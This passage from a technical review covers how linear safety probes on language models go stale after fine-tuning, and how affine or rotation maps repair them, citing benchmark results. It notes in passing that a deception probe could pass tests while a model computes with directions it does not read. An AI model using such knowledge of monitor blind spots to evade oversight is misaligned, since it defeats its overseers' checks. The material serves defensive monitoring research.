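Duan doesn't report the spread of the 42 values or the rule for choosing these cells from the grid of 2,520, so a minority could have real losses that don't show up in the median. The recovery fraction for a single cell is also noisy. With about 150 held-out examples per class, an AUC near 0.85 has a standard error of roughly 0.02. In a cell that lost 0.05, a 0.02 error in the fresh probe's AUC shifts the recovery fraction by 0.4. Scoring all the probes on the same examples cancels some of this noise.

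Measuring how similar the two sets of activations are is a poor substitute for testing with labels, because similarity scores can fail to separate a damaged model from an intact one. In *Geometric Drift Metrics are Insufficient*, Tonmoy (2026) fine-tuned a text-embedding model for search in two ways on the same corpus. Both versions ended up equally far from the original by two measures. Centered kernel alignment, which compares the pattern of similarities among inputs, was about 0.83, and a score for how well each text kept its nearest neighbours was about 0.48. The version trained to match queries with relevant passages still searched about as well as the original, but the version trained to fill in missing words lost 10.2 points of ranking quality on one benchmark and 12.7 on another. This drop doesn't prove that information was lost, because search uses the embeddings as they are, more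 like a frozen probe than a fresh one.

### When fresh probes fail too

Dingeto describes two cases of real loss, with different causes. In one, the training objective pulled each activation toward its own reconstruction, which always misses something. Each activation is x = p + r, where p is the part the reconstruction reproduces and r, at right angles to p, is the part it misses. The squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction is |r|². Training can reduce this distance by shrinking r, without improving the reconstruction, and whatever the model encoded in r shrinks too.

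This happened at every strength of the pull that Dingeto tried and from every initialisation. Perplexity didn't change, which is possible because a model can drop information that it doesn't need for predicting later words. In one of Dingeto's story templates, for instance, the place and the object appear only before the point where the probe reads, so losing them there should have little effect on the model's predictions. Dingeto gives no accuracy figures for these fresh probes, so we know the direction of the effect but not its size.

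Shrinking alone doesn't destroy information. If r shrinks to a tenth of its size, a fresh probe can recover it with weights ten times as large. The information is lost only when r reaches zero or falls below noise that hasn't shrunk. But regularisation penalises large weights, so a regularised probe may fail well before that point. Before concluding that the information is lost, it makes sense to refit with a weaker penalty or to standardise the activations using the new checkpoint's means and standard deviations.

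In Dingeto's other case, the new training loss had no term that targeted the content. Dingeto had trained Pythia-160M with auxiliary heads, which are small linear predictors that read the activations at one layer. The loss on these heads kept it possible to read whether each of 64 common words occurred in the preceding stretch of text, and which of those words stood eight tokens back. Dingeto then removed the heads, trained the model on 131 million tokens of web text with the ordinary language-modelling loss, and fitted new probes during this training. A control model that never had heads went through the same training.

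| Further steps | Word presence (AUC), after heads | Word presence (AUC), control | Word identity (accuracy), after heads | Word identity (accuracy), control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.983 | 0.768 | 99.1% | 11.5% |
| 250 | 0.827 | 0.769 | 32.0% | 15.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.806 | 0.771 | 18.0% | 11.8% |
| 2,000 | 0.789 | 0.770 | 16.9% | 13.6% |

The presence figures cover one of two groups of supervised words, and the other group behaved similarly. An AUC of 0.789 is still far above chance, but a control model without heads reaches 0.77. The heads had added 0.215, of which 73% was gone after 250 steps and 91% after 2,000. Realigning a frozen probe couldn't have recovered the lost part.

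To check whether the switch to web text was responsible, Dingeto repeated the run on unseen text from the original training distribution. The AUC fell to 0.790, almost the same as with web text. Words that the heads had never covered stayed at about 0.80 throughout the main run. This is evidence against general shrinkage of the activations, which should have made those words harder to read too. Each run used one seed, and the model is small. Applying the heads at every tenth step preserved much more of the content.

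The results for the unsupervised words suggest that information a model uses for its own predictions is more likely to survive continued training than information that is present only because of an extra loss. If that is right, a property such as harmfulness, which a chat model needs to decide whether to refuse, should be lost less easily than the information about Dingeto's word lists. Duan's median of 0.981 is consistent with this, but nobody has compared the two kinds of information in the same large model.

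### Successes that mislead

A fresh probe can also score well without reading the property. A linear probe in d dimensions can fit any labelling of d + 1 examples, even a random one, unless the examples all lie on a single hyperplane. Duan fitted each probe on at most 595 examples in a space of more than 2,000 dimensions, so a perfect score on the training examples would not be evidence that the probe reads the property. Testing the probe on held-out examples solves this problem, but another remains.

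Suppose the harmful prompts in the labelled set are mostly about weapons and drugs, and the harmless ones mostly about cooking and travel. If training erased harmfulness but left the topics readable, a fresh probe would learn the topics and score well on held-out prompts about the same topics. The tester would wrongly conclude that the information about harmfulness had moved, and would fit a map to recover it even though it was lost.

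Control labels measure how much accuracy a probe can gain by recognising topics. The tester gives each topic a random label, applies it to all prompts about that topic, and fits a probe with the usual settings. These labels are unrelated to harmfulness, so any accuracy above chance on new prompts about the same topics comes from recognising the topics. If the probe does almost as well on the control labels as on the real ones, its success on the real ones is weak evidence that it detects harmfulness. The other safeguard is to hold out whole topics, as Tsatsos did with the eight groups of XSTest prompts. Duan removed exact duplicates and kept prompts with a shared template on the same side of the split, which is less strict but prevents the most obvious leaks.

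Controls can leak information too. In a separate experiment, Dingeto estimated a probe's chance score by comparing each prediction with the activation in the next row of the dataset. The score was 0.163, well above chance, because neighbouring rows often came from two positions in the same document and contained the same facts. Shifting by half the dataset brought the score down to chance. Splitting activations randomly by token causes the same problem, so they should be split by document.

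### Failures that mislead

When a fresh linear probe fails, the model may still encode the property in a form that no linear probe can read. Take two coordinates, each either +1 or −1, and suppose the property is present when they are equal. The positive cases are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the negative cases are (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both groups have a mean of zero, and no straight line separates them. A small network with one hidden layer separates them easily, because it can compute something like a product. A tester can therefore fit such a network on the same examples, using the same control labels to check for memorisation, which nonlinear probes are even better at than linear ones.

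If the nonlinear probe succeeds, the model still encodes the property, but an affine map can't repair the frozen linear probe at that layer because it can't turn a product into a sum. The probe's owner would need a nonlinear monitor or a different layer.

The choice of layer and readout can matter a lot. In Qwen-2.5-7B, Dingeto examined 316 factual details that a text description of an activation had got wrong, and looked for the correct word in the activations using both a trained linear probe and the model's own output layer, applied directly to the activation. At the layer in question, the output layer ranked the correct word in its top 50 in 0.6% of cases, and six layers later it did so in 10.1%. The trained probe rose only from 4.7% to 6.0%, so a sweep of the layers with that probe alone would have shown almost no change. Even the better readout missed about nine in ten details, and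 we can't tell whether the information about those was absent or just hard to reach.

### Old features on new inputs

So far, the information has either moved or gone. Fine-tuning can also leave a direction where it was and change which inputs activate it.

The evidence comes from sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. These vectors are called features, and many correspond to something a person can name, such as Python code. In *Feature Drift* (2026), Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on six base models of 2 to 9 billion parameters, then applied the same dictionaries to the chat versions of those models. Each dictionary had 65,536 features, with 100 active at a time.

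The old dictionaries' directions still worked for the chat models. Moving from pretraining text to chat text raised the share of variance the dictionaries failed to explain by about 5 percentage points, and moving from the base model to the chat model added another 2 to 3. Galichin and colleagues then picked out the tokens whose activations had changed most, those with a cosine similarity below 0.9 between the base and chat models. These made up 13% to 17% of tokens, depending on depth. On these tokens, only 10% to 50% of the features active in either model were active in both.

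Galichin and colleagues also looked for features in Gemma-2-2B that respond more to harmful than to harmless instructions. Only five features were among the 64 strongest in both the base model and the chat model. Interventions with the chat model's features changed how often it refused. The small overlap probably overstates the effect of fine-tuning, because the prompt format differed as well as the weights. They read the chat model at the last token of its chat template and the base model at a line break after the instruction.

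*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on a varied set of tasks left the overall geometry of the activations largely unchanged but changed the sparse features substantially. Features for code changed even when the training task involved no programming. As with Tonmoy's result, a similarity score for the whole space would not have shown these changes.

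Average feature activations can also miss changes in which inputs activate a feature. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) uses one fixed dictionary for all checkpoints and defines a feature's drift as the change in its mean activation from the first checkpoint to the last. It also measures the share of examples on which the feature fires. These measures are sensible for finding features that training strengthened or suppressed. But if a feature fires equally strongly on 10% of inputs before training and on a different 10% afterwards, its mean activation and firing rate are unchanged and its drift is zero, yet a probe that relied on it may have become useless. Detecting this change requires comparing the two checkpoints input by input.

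A change in when features fire can look just like moved information in the fresh-probe test. The frozen probe fails because its direction now responds to other inputs, and the fresh probe succeeds by combining other features, yet the coordinates haven't rotated or stretched. A linear map can repair the old probe only if the old score is still close to a linear function of the new activations, which may no longer be true after such a change. A successful fresh probe is therefore necessary for realignment to work but doesn't guarantee it.

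### Behaviour changes before representations do

A model's behaviour may not show what it still encodes. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models* that a model can stop producing something and lose the underlying information at very different times.

Luo and colleagues used an artificial grammar in which every hidden symbol is known. A root symbol expands into a pair of symbols, each of these expands into another pair, and after four levels the result is a sequence of 16 tokens. In the main experiment, every symbol has six interchangeable expansions, and no two symbols share one, so the tokens determine the whole tree above them. They trained a small transformer on the full grammar, then fine-tuned it on sequences that used only three of the six expansions.

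The model soon almost stopped generating the deleted expansions. To see whether it still recognised them, Luo and colleagues refitted a linear probe for the hidden symbol at each checkpoint. They fitted it only on sequences with kept expansions and tested it on sequences where that symbol had a deleted expansion. They probed every layer and reported the best result. Accuracy stayed close to 1 long after this change in generation and fell only after orders of magnitude more training steps.

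This test is stricter than an ordinary fresh probe because the probe is fitted without any deleted expansions. Its accuracy could fall just because the model has begun to represent kept and deleted expansions differently, in which case a probe fitted on both might still work. But other measurements suggest that the model did lose information. Late in fine-tuning, it also got worse at predicting what follows a context with deleted expansions. And when Luo and colleagues trained it on the full grammar again, its earlier advantage over an untrained network had vanished at every level except the root, though they ran this relearning test with only one seed.

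The two changes may take such different times because they depend differently on the learning rate η. Adam, the optimizer in these runs, makes each weight's step roughly as large as η, whatever the size of the gradient. In t steps, a weight moves about ηt if the steps keep pointing the same way, and about η√t if their signs are random. The time needed to move a given distance is therefore proportional to 1/η in the first case and 1/η² in the second. When Luo and colleagues varied the learning rate tenfold, the time to lose the behaviour scaled as 1/η and the time to lose the representation as 1/η². This is consistent with a steady push on the behaviour and accumulated noise in the representation. Halving the learning rate should slow drift from this noise about fourfold, compared with about eightfold in Pashakhanloo and Koulakov's network, because Adam rescales the gradients.

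In another experiment, Luo and colleagues changed the loss so that it stopped lowering the probability of tokens that were already very unlikely. The deleted expansions then levelled off at a low rate, but the representation decayed along the same curve as before. A pull toward the pretrained weights delayed the decay or, if strong enough, prevented it during the run. Strong weight decay, which pulls the weights toward zero, made the decay happen sooner.

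The same order of events appeared in a 34-million-parameter model trained on mixed English and French and then fine-tuned on English alone. The model stopped producing French well before step 100, but its internal distinction between coherent and scrambled French sentences faded only later. Luo and colleagues saw this delay only in limited cases with Qwen2.5-Coder models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, so it isn't clear how far the result extends to larger models.

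Dingeto's word lists faded within a few hundred steps, which seems too fast for a slow random drift. The lists may have taken up room the model could use for prediction, so that training on the ordinary loss steadily removed them. Dingeto estimated that keeping them raised prediction loss slightly, by 0.010 nats, but the interval around that estimate includes zero. Whatever the cause, a successful fresh probe shows only that the information is present at the checkpoint on which the probe was fitted, so the test needs repeating if training continues.

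A probe can also read content that has hardly any influence on the model's output. In Dingeto's models, replacing the activation at a point where probes could read the content changed behaviour by only about 0.003. This may not matter for a probe that detects harmful requests, because the label describes the request. But a deception probe is supposed to track something the model is doing, and it could pass the fresh-probe test on labelled examples while the model computes with directions the probe doesn't read.

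## Fitting a linear map from paired activations

When a fresh probe works on the new checkpoint but the frozen one fails, the probe's owner can fit an affine map, without labels, that estimates the old checkpoint's activations from the new checkpoint's activations on the same input. Dingeto restored old probes this way in all nine cases, and Duan reports success in all 111 cells that needed repair. Fitting the map is ordinary linear regression, so we can work out exactly how it affects a probe, including which of the probe's faults it does not fix.

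### The procedure

Let x be an activation from the old checkpoint, and x′ the activation from the new checkpoint for the same input, at the same layer and token position.

1. Collect n texts of the kind the probe will read in use. They don't need labels.
2. Run both checkpoints on every text and save the pairs (x′ᵢ, xᵢ).
3. Choose the matrix A and the constant vector c that minimise Σ|Ax′ᵢ + c − xᵢ|² + λ|A|², where |A|² is the sum of the squared entries of A.
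4. For each new input, compute Ax′ + c and apply the frozen probe to the result.

The first term in step 3 measures how far the mapped activations are from the old ones. The second is a ridge penalty, which discourages large entries in A, and λ sets its strength. With λ = 0, the fit is ordinary least squares.

The minimum has a closed form. For any A, the best c makes the average error zero, so c = μ − Aμ′, where μ and μ′ are the mean old and new activations. Substituting this leaves only the deviations from the means, uᵢ = xᵢ − μ and u′ᵢ = x′ᵢ − μ′. Let C = Σu′ᵢu′ᵢᵀ, which records how the new coordinates vary together, and S = Σuᵢu′ᵢᵀ, which records how the old coordinates vary with the new ones. Setting the derivative with respect to A to zero gives A(C + λI) = S, so

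A = S(C + λI)⁻¹ and c = μ − Aμ′.

The inverse always exists when λ is above zero. Without the penalty, it exists only if the new activations vary in every direction, which requires at least d + 1 pairs for activations with d numbers. In Qwen2.5-7B, the larger of Duan's two models, d is 3,584. Solving for A at that size takes seconds, so most of the computing time goes to running the two checkpoints on the texts.

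### Why the map runs from new to old

The map should go from new activations to old ones, because the deployed model produces new activations and the probe's weights refer to the old coordinates. Fitting the map in this direction usually works better than fitting one from old to new and inverting it. Suppose training shrank one coordinate to a tenth of its size and added unrelated noise, so that x′ = 0.1x + e, where x has variance 1 and e has variance 0.01. Inverting the map multiplies x′ by 10, which gives x + 10e. The error has variance 1, which is no better than guessing the mean of x every time. Regressing x on x′ gives a factor of 5 and an error variance of 0.5, because regression accounts for the noise that inversion ignores.

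It is also a mistake to apply the old-to-new map to the probe's weights w, as though w were an activation. In an earlier example, the old coordinates were s + n and n, the probe (1, −1) recovered s, and training tripled the second coordinate. Tripling the second weight as well gives (1, −3). On the new activation (s + n, 3n), that probe computes s − 8n, which is worse than the frozen probe's s − 2n. The correct weights, (1, −⅓), come from the new-to-old map.

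*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) uses both rules. To carry a probe from model A to model B, it multiplies the probe's weights by the transpose of the map from B to A. To carry a steering vector, which is a vector added to the activations to change the model's behaviour, it applies the map from A to B. The two rules agree only if the map is a pure rotation, because the transpose of a matrix is also its inverse only in that case.

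### How many pairs the map needs

Whether there are enough pairs to fit the map depends on the activation width, d. The map predicts each old coordinate using d weights and a constant. With d + 1 pairs or fewer, it can usually fit them perfectly even if the old and new activations are matched incorrectly, so near-zero error on those pairs is not evidence that the map works.

When the number of pairs n exceeds the number of values per activation d, the error on new inputs is about n/(n − d) times the unavoidable error, assuming normally distributed activations and no penalty. The unavoidable error comes from the part of the old activation that no affine map of the new one can predict. Dingeto used about 7,000 pairs, which would put the error about 4% above this minimum for the small story models (d = 256) and about 12% above it for Pythia-160M (d = 768). For Qwen2.5-7B, the same number of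 pairs would give about twice the minimum error. If the drift is almost exactly affine, the unavoidable error is close to zero and doubling it does no harm. Pairs from neighbouring tokens of one document are similar to each other, so they improve the fit less than the same number of independent pairs would.

A ridge penalty makes the map less sensitive to a shortage of pairs, but it can remove the property the probe detects. Along a principal direction in which the new activations have variance v, ridge keeps a share v/(v + λ/n) of the least-squares coefficient. If λ/n = 1, it keeps 99% where v is 100 but only 9% where v is 0.1. Duan suspects that personal information lies in low-variance directions. If so, privacy probes would be the first to lose accuracy when the penalty is too strong.

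The usual remedy is to choose the penalty λ on held-out pairs. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* fits its maps on 12,800 neutral texts and chooses the penalty on another 3,200. For repairing a probe, it makes sense to choose the λ that brings the probe's scores on the mapped activations, w·(Ax′ + c), closest to its scores on the old ones, w·x. The error over the whole activation depends mostly on high-variance directions, which the probe may ignore.

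Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Ventriloquist LLMs*, fitted a map between two separately trained models of 7 and 8 billion parameters and measured how its test error depended on the amount of data. The error fell quickly up to 1,000 samples and then levelled off. They describe the samples as activation pairs, but each sample was probably a text with hundreds of tokens, because 4,000 questions in another of their experiments produced about 1.55 million token pairs. Their result therefore doesn't show that 1,000 token pairs are enough.

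### Which texts to use

The choice of texts can matter more than their number. Gorbett and Jana trained a linear classifier on one model's embeddings (vectors that represent whole texts), froze it, and applied it to embeddings mapped from another model. They fitted the maps without labels, some on texts from the classification task and others on unrelated text from Wikipedia and film reviews. The accuracies below are for a classifier trained on OpenAI's embeddings and applied to mapped embeddings from Qwen.

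| Task | OpenAI's own embeddings | Map from task texts | Map from unrelated texts | Unrelated texts plus 128 task texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, 4 topics | 92.6% | 91.9% | 79.7% | 89.2% |
| DBpedia, 14 categories | 99.0% | 98.7% | 66.7% | 95.8% |
| TREC, 6 question types | 96.0% | 95.6% | 58.4% | 83.6% |

On DBpedia, the map fitted on unrelated texts lost about a third of the accuracy, and adding 128 task texts recovered most of the loss. This may be because the relation between the two models isn't exactly affine, so a map that fits one kind of text is slightly wrong for another. The unrelated texts may also vary little in the directions the task depends on. Two checkpoints of one model should differ less than models from two companies, but neither Dingeto nor Duan reports this comparison for checkpoints. A maintainer whose monitor is meant to detect rare harmful requests should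 fit the map on prompts likely to include some, because ordinary traffic is almost entirely harmless.

Token position also matters when choosing activation pairs. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) fitted maps on web text, which contains no chat-template markers. Steering vectors for following instructions, computed at the last token of chat-formatted prompts, transferred poorly through these maps. Chen and colleagues suspect the missing markers were the cause but didn't test this, and their instruction data was also small. For a probe that reads the last token of a chat-formatted prompt, the safest pairs come from that position.

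### The repaired probe is another linear probe

By the same algebra as for drift, applying the frozen probe to a mapped activation gives

w·(Ax′ + c) + b = (Aᵀw)·x′ + (b + w·c).

The right-hand side is a linear probe on the new activations, with weights Aᵀw and offset b + w·c. For example, let w = (2, −1) and b = 0.5, and let the map have

A = [[0, 1], [−1, 0]] and c = (0.2, 0).

Then Aᵀw = (1, 2), and the new offset is 0.5 + 2 × 0.2 = 0.9. For the new activation x′ = (3, 1), multiplying by A gives (1, −3), and adding c gives (1.2, −3). The frozen probe scores this as 2 × 1.2 + 3 + 0.5 = 5.9. The new probe, applied directly to x′, also gives 3 + 2 + 0.9 = 5.9.

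Chen and colleagues derive the same rule for the weights. They usually omit the constant when they transfer a direction from one model to another. Leaving it out doesn't change the ranking, so the AUC stays the same, but a monitor with a fixed threshold needs the constant. If the old probe standardised its inputs, the means and standard deviations have to go into w and b before the calculation.

Once the maintainer has computed the new weights and offset, they no longer need the map. In Qwen2.5-7B, A has 12.8 million entries and the new probe has only 3,585 numbers, so the repaired monitor takes no more compute to run than the original. This works only for linear probes. A nonlinear monitor needs the mapped activation as input.

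### Why no new labels are needed

The squared error in step 3 is a sum over the old coordinates, so the fit consists of d separate regressions. Row k of A predicts the k-th old coordinate from the whole new activation, and every row uses the same predictors and penalty. Such regressions are linear in their targets, so the regression for a weighted sum of targets is the same weighted sum of their regressions. The old probe's score is a weighted sum of the old coordinates plus a constant, so adding the rows of A with the probe's weights gives the regression of that score on the new activations.

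The algebra confirms it. From the closed form,

Aᵀw = (C + λI)⁻¹Sᵀw, and Sᵀw = Σu′ᵢ(w·uᵢ).

Here w·uᵢ is the old probe's score on text i, minus its average score. The formula is the ridge solution for predicting these scores from x′ with penalty λ, and the offset b + w·c also matches. Fitting the full map and then applying the probe is therefore the same as running the old probe on the old checkpoint and fitting a regression that predicts its scores from the new activations. This holds for plain least squares or for ridge with one common penalty. It fails if the map must be a rotation or have limited rank, because the rows of A then can't be fitted separately.

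So the old scores replace the labels that a fresh probe would need. The original labels affect the result only through w. A team that saved its monitor's scores together with the prompts can repair the monitor without the old checkpoint. For a single probe, the direct regression is also simpler than fitting millions of entries in A. The full map is useful when many probes read the same layer, since it repairs them all at once.

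The repair is meant to reproduce the old probe's scores, including the wrong ones. If the old probe flagged a harmless question about killing a Python process, a perfect map would make the repaired probe flag it too. The repaired probe would also keep the effects of mistakes in the original labels and any reliance on particular words. A new probe trained on the new model doesn't have this limit, and it can outperform a repaired one where the new model separates the classes better.

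When the fit is imperfect, the repaired probe can be better or worse than the original. The regression keeps only the part of the old score that a linear function of the new activations can predict. The AUC rises if the discarded part was mostly noise and falls if it carried information about the property. Having too few pairs adds further error, which is a good reason to leave a working probe alone. In Tsatsos's tests, old probes lost almost no accuracy, so a map had little to repair.

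### Nine cases out of nine

Dingeto's nine cases match the failures described earlier. Three are probes that lost accuracy during continued training, and six are pairs of models trained from different random seeds. In all nine, an affine map fitted on about 7,000 activation pairs restored what Dingeto calls native performance, presumably the probe's accuracy on its own model. A rotation alone recovered only about half of the lost performance.

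Only three of the nine cases involve continued training. The other six involve models from different seeds, which are arguably a harder test because the models start from different random weights. The old probes were near chance in both situations, so a large gain can't come from probes that already worked.

Dingeto doesn't say how close to the original accuracy a probe had to come, which texts supplied the pairs, or whether the fit used a penalty. As with the decay test, the models may have been the story models. If so, every text came from one template, and the new texts resembled the fitting texts far more closely than a real monitor's inputs would. The result is strong evidence that a single affine map can undo a complete failure, but it comes from small models.

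### Duan's repair grid

Duan tested repair on 216 cells of the larger benchmark, covering all four monitors and three fine-tuning updates. For each model, update and layer, Duan fitted one map on unlabelled prompts that didn't overlap with the test prompts, and all probes at that layer shared it. There were five options, in order of increasing effort: leave the probe alone, realign the activations without labels, recalibrate the scores, fit a small classifier on a few labels, or retrain the probe fully. Duan chose the first option that met the success criterion for each cell. In 105 cells the probe was not stale enough to need repair, and in the other 111 realignment was enough.

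| Monitor | Cells repaired, of 54 | Change in AUC before repair | AUC after realignment | AUC on the base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 51 | −0.13 to −0.15 | 0.853–0.861 | 0.855 |
| Harmfulness | 27 | −0.017 for the privacy adapter; larger for safety updates | 0.954–0.958 | 0.951 |
| High-stakes | 24 | −0.013 to −0.045 | not reported | not reported |
| Refusal | 9 | −0.001 to −0.010 | not reported | not reported |

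The privacy row is the most informative because these probes had lost the most and returned to their original level. Their recovery fractions ranged from 0.92 to 1.02, and the harmfulness probes' fractions ranged from 0.99 to 1.11. A fraction above 1 means the repaired probe did slightly better than the original had on the old model. In a separate set of 42 cells, Duan's fresh probes had a median of 0.981, so realignment without labels did about as well as retraining with labels.

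Duan ran two controls. The first replaced the fitted map with a random orthogonal matrix, to check that an arbitrary change of coordinates doesn't help. The second fitted a map on shuffled pairs, matching each new activation with the old activation of a different prompt. Shuffling keeps the mean and covariance of both sets and removes only the link between them. With enough pairs, the best A is close to zero, so the map sends almost every input to the average old activation. The probe's scores then hardly differ, and their order is close to random.

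Duan reports large negative recovery for both controls. For a privacy probe that fell from 0.855 to 0.715, a control that left the probe at chance (0.5) would give a recovery of (0.5 − 0.715)/(0.855 − 0.715), or about −1.5. So the repair depends on pairing activations from the same inputs in both checkpoints, and matching the overall distributions of activations isn't enough.

The count of 111 out of 111 is weaker evidence than these AUC values. A cell counted as repaired if realignment recovered at least half of the lost AUC or brought the AUC above 0.70, and many stale probes were already above 0.70. In the full benchmark, fine-tuning caused 752 drops of at least 0.05, and only 231 of those probes ended below 0.70. The other 521, or 69%, would have met the second condition without repair. No refusal probe fell below 0.70, so a map that changed nothing would have passed in all nine refusal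 cells. Duan must have used a further rule, which the paper doesn't state, to decide which cells needed repair, since otherwise leaving the probe alone would have been the easiest way to pass in these cells.

The 111 repairs are also far from independent, because two models, three updates and six layers allow at most 36 different maps.

Duan doesn't specify the type of map or the number of pairs either. The formula in the paper multiplies the activation by a matrix and adds no constant, which makes little difference to AUC but could matter for a threshold. The paper reports the "best label-free AUC", which suggests that Duan tried several maps and reported the best one. If Duan used the test labels to choose it, the reported values are somewhat too high. With closely related maps and a few hundred test examples, this would probably add around 0.01 to the AUC, which could explain why repaired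 probes sometimes beat the originals but not a gain of 0.14 for the privacy probes. The finding that a linear map repairs the probes therefore holds for privacy and harmfulness, but the paper gives too little detail to judge the repairs of the other two monitors.

*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) also tested this repair. It fitted a ridge map on activations from the same prompts run through the old and new models, and kept both the probe and its threshold. The researchers had preregistered a prediction that the map would do worse than no repair in at least four of seven model pairs. At the main layer they studied, it did worse in none. This shows only that the map did no harm there, but it is useful evidence because the researchers had expected harm.

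### Maps between different models

Affine maps can also connect models that never shared weights, a harder test than connecting two checkpoints. Without a map, a probe trained on one model fails on the other even if their dimensions match. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 both have 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation, so a probe for one runs on the other without modification. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), probes transferred this way had an average AUC of 0.480 on trivia tasks, compared with 0.966 on the model they were trained on.

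The same study raised the average to 0.940 by describing each activation through its relation to the activations of 300 anchor inputs, which both models process. This method also relies on paired inputs, but the probe must be trained on these descriptions from the start, so the method can't repair a frozen probe trained on raw activations.

Chen and colleagues mapped raw activations between models of different sizes in the same family. They trained a map in each direction by gradient descent on up to 180,000 web texts, with a penalty that pushed the two maps towards being inverses of each other. They then applied probes trained on Pythia-70M to mapped activations from Pythia-160M. Averaged over eight classification tasks, the transferred probes were about as accurate as probes trained directly on the larger model.

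Transfer was less reliable for probes that read only a few sparse-autoencoder features. These probes worked on most tasks but did badly on programming code and on identifying languages. Refitting their weights on the same features fixed this, so the map had preserved the information but the old weights no longer fit it. An average over tasks can hide such failures, which is a reason to check each probe separately.

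A map can be accurate enough for a probe and still lose information the model uses. When Chen and colleagues mapped the larger model's activations into the smaller model and ran them through its remaining layers, the prediction loss was 8% to 17% higher than the smaller model's normal loss, depending on the model family. A probe reads a single direction and is unaffected by errors orthogonal to it, but the later layers use many directions.

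Gorbett and Jana mapped between models from different developers. Across four tasks and several pairs of embedding models, a frozen classifier lost between 0.2 and 5.8 percentage points of accuracy when the map was fitted on task texts. The loss was larger on a harder task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, where accuracy fell from 87.9% to 78.5% for a map from Qwen to Mistral. Unlike checkpoints of one model, different models split text into different tokens, so for their experiments on single tokens, Gorbett and Jana had to match tokens by where they end in the text.

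Gorbett and Jana also concluded that linear compatibility exists only in the last one or two layers. Monitors often read middle layers, but the test is poor evidence that a probe there can't be repaired. With mapped middle-layer activations, the target model answered none of 100 multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 58% or 70% for final-layer activations, depending on the direction of the map. However, their description suggests that they sent the mapped activations straight to the target model's output head and skipped the layers in between. Even the target's own middle-layer activations would probably give poor results this way, because the head is trained to read the last layer's output. Chen and colleagues ran the remaining layers, and their maps between middle layers worked.

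## How much a rotation alone repairs

An affine map can turn, stretch and shear the activations, while a rotation can only turn them. In Dingeto's small models, affine maps restored all of the old probes' lost accuracy, but the best rotation restored only about half. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, reports much better scores for a single rotation, even between models that never shared weights. Part of the disagreement arises because the two studies measured different things. In the example below, one rotation regains 93% of a probe's lost AUC but only 64% of the lost distance between its classes.

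### The best rotation in closed form

Take the paired activations from the affine fit and subtract the means, which leaves uᵢ for the old checkpoint and u′ᵢ for the new one. The Procrustes rotation is the orthogonal matrix R (a matrix with RᵀR = I) that minimises

Σ|Ru′ᵢ − uᵢ|² = Σ|Ru′ᵢ|² + Σ|uᵢ|² − 2Σuᵢ·Ru′ᵢ.

An orthogonal matrix doesn't change lengths, so the first term on the right is Σ|u′ᵢ|² for every R. The second term doesn't involve R either, so the best R maximizes Σuᵢ·Ru′ᵢ. This sum equals tr(RSᵀ), where S = Σuᵢu′ᵢᵀ is the cross-covariance matrix from the affine fit and tr, the trace, is the sum of the diagonal entries.

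The singular value decomposition writes S as UDVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and D is diagonal, with entries dₖ that are never negative. Substituting this and moving Uᵀ to the front, which leaves the trace unchanged, gives

tr(RSᵀ) = tr(UᵀRV·D) = Σzₖₖdₖ, with Z = UᵀRV.

Z is a product of orthogonal matrices, so it is orthogonal too, and no entry of an orthogonal matrix exceeds 1. The sum is largest when every zₖₖ equals 1. Then Z is the identity, and

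R = UVᵀ.

Yu and Guth (2026), in *Localizing Transfer Between Memorization Tasks*, use the same formula, also mapping new activations to old, to keep an image classifier's layers consistent after replacing part of its weights. The rotation uses only the directions in U and V and ignores the sizes in D, so unlike the affine solution, A = S(C + λI)⁻¹, it doesn't need the inverse of a covariance matrix.

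Like an affine map, the repair also needs a constant, c = μ − Rμ′. This constant alone corrects a shift of the mean, which can happen when developers train a model against its own probe. *Beyond Coordinate Gauge* (2026) makes the same correction when it transfers the final layer of one classifier to another network, and it always transfers the weights and the offset together.

The solution may include a reflection. Some researchers prevent this by flipping the sign of the direction with the smallest dₖ, but there is no reason to do this when repairing a probe.

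Computing the rotation takes little memory. *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training* (Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues, 2026) adds up the products of paired activations batch by batch, keeps running sums for the means, and discards the activations. So memory use depends on the activation width, not the number of pairs. The same method works for the affine fit, which needs one more matrix, C.

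The formula dates from 1966, when Peter Schönemann published the general solution. It later became a standard tool for word vectors, the fixed vectors that earlier language software assigned to each word. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues at Google fitted a linear map on a few thousand translated word pairs and used it to map the vectors of one language into the space of another. Other researchers then restricted the map to a rotation and got more accurate translations. Rotations suit word translation because it usually compares vectors by angle, which rotations preserve. A probe can also depend on differences in scale between coordinates, so success with word vectors doesn't guarantee success with probes.

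### What a rotation leaves in place

A rotation preserves lengths and angles, so it also preserves the distance between any two activations and the variances along their principal directions. (The first principal direction is the one with the most variance, and each later one has the most variance among directions perpendicular to those before it.) A maintainer can therefore compare these variances in the old and new activations before fitting any map. If they differ by more than sampling error, training did more than rotate the activations, though matching variances don't prove that the change was a rotation.

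Any square matrix M can be written as a rotation times a stretch, M = QP. The matrix Q is orthogonal and may include a reflection, while P is symmetric and multiplies lengths by fixed factors along perpendicular axes. This polar decomposition follows from the singular value decomposition M = UDVᵀ, with Q = UVᵀ and P = VDVᵀ. A shear, for example, is a rotation combined with a stretch.

Suppose training changed each old activation x into Mx, and the old activations varied equally in all directions. Then S is proportional to Mᵀ, so the Procrustes rotation is Qᵀ. Applying it to Mx = QPx gives Px, so the probe reads activations that are still stretched but no longer turned. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. The directions with the most variance then have the most influence on the fit, and the best rotation is no longer exactly Qᵀ.

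### A shear, worked through

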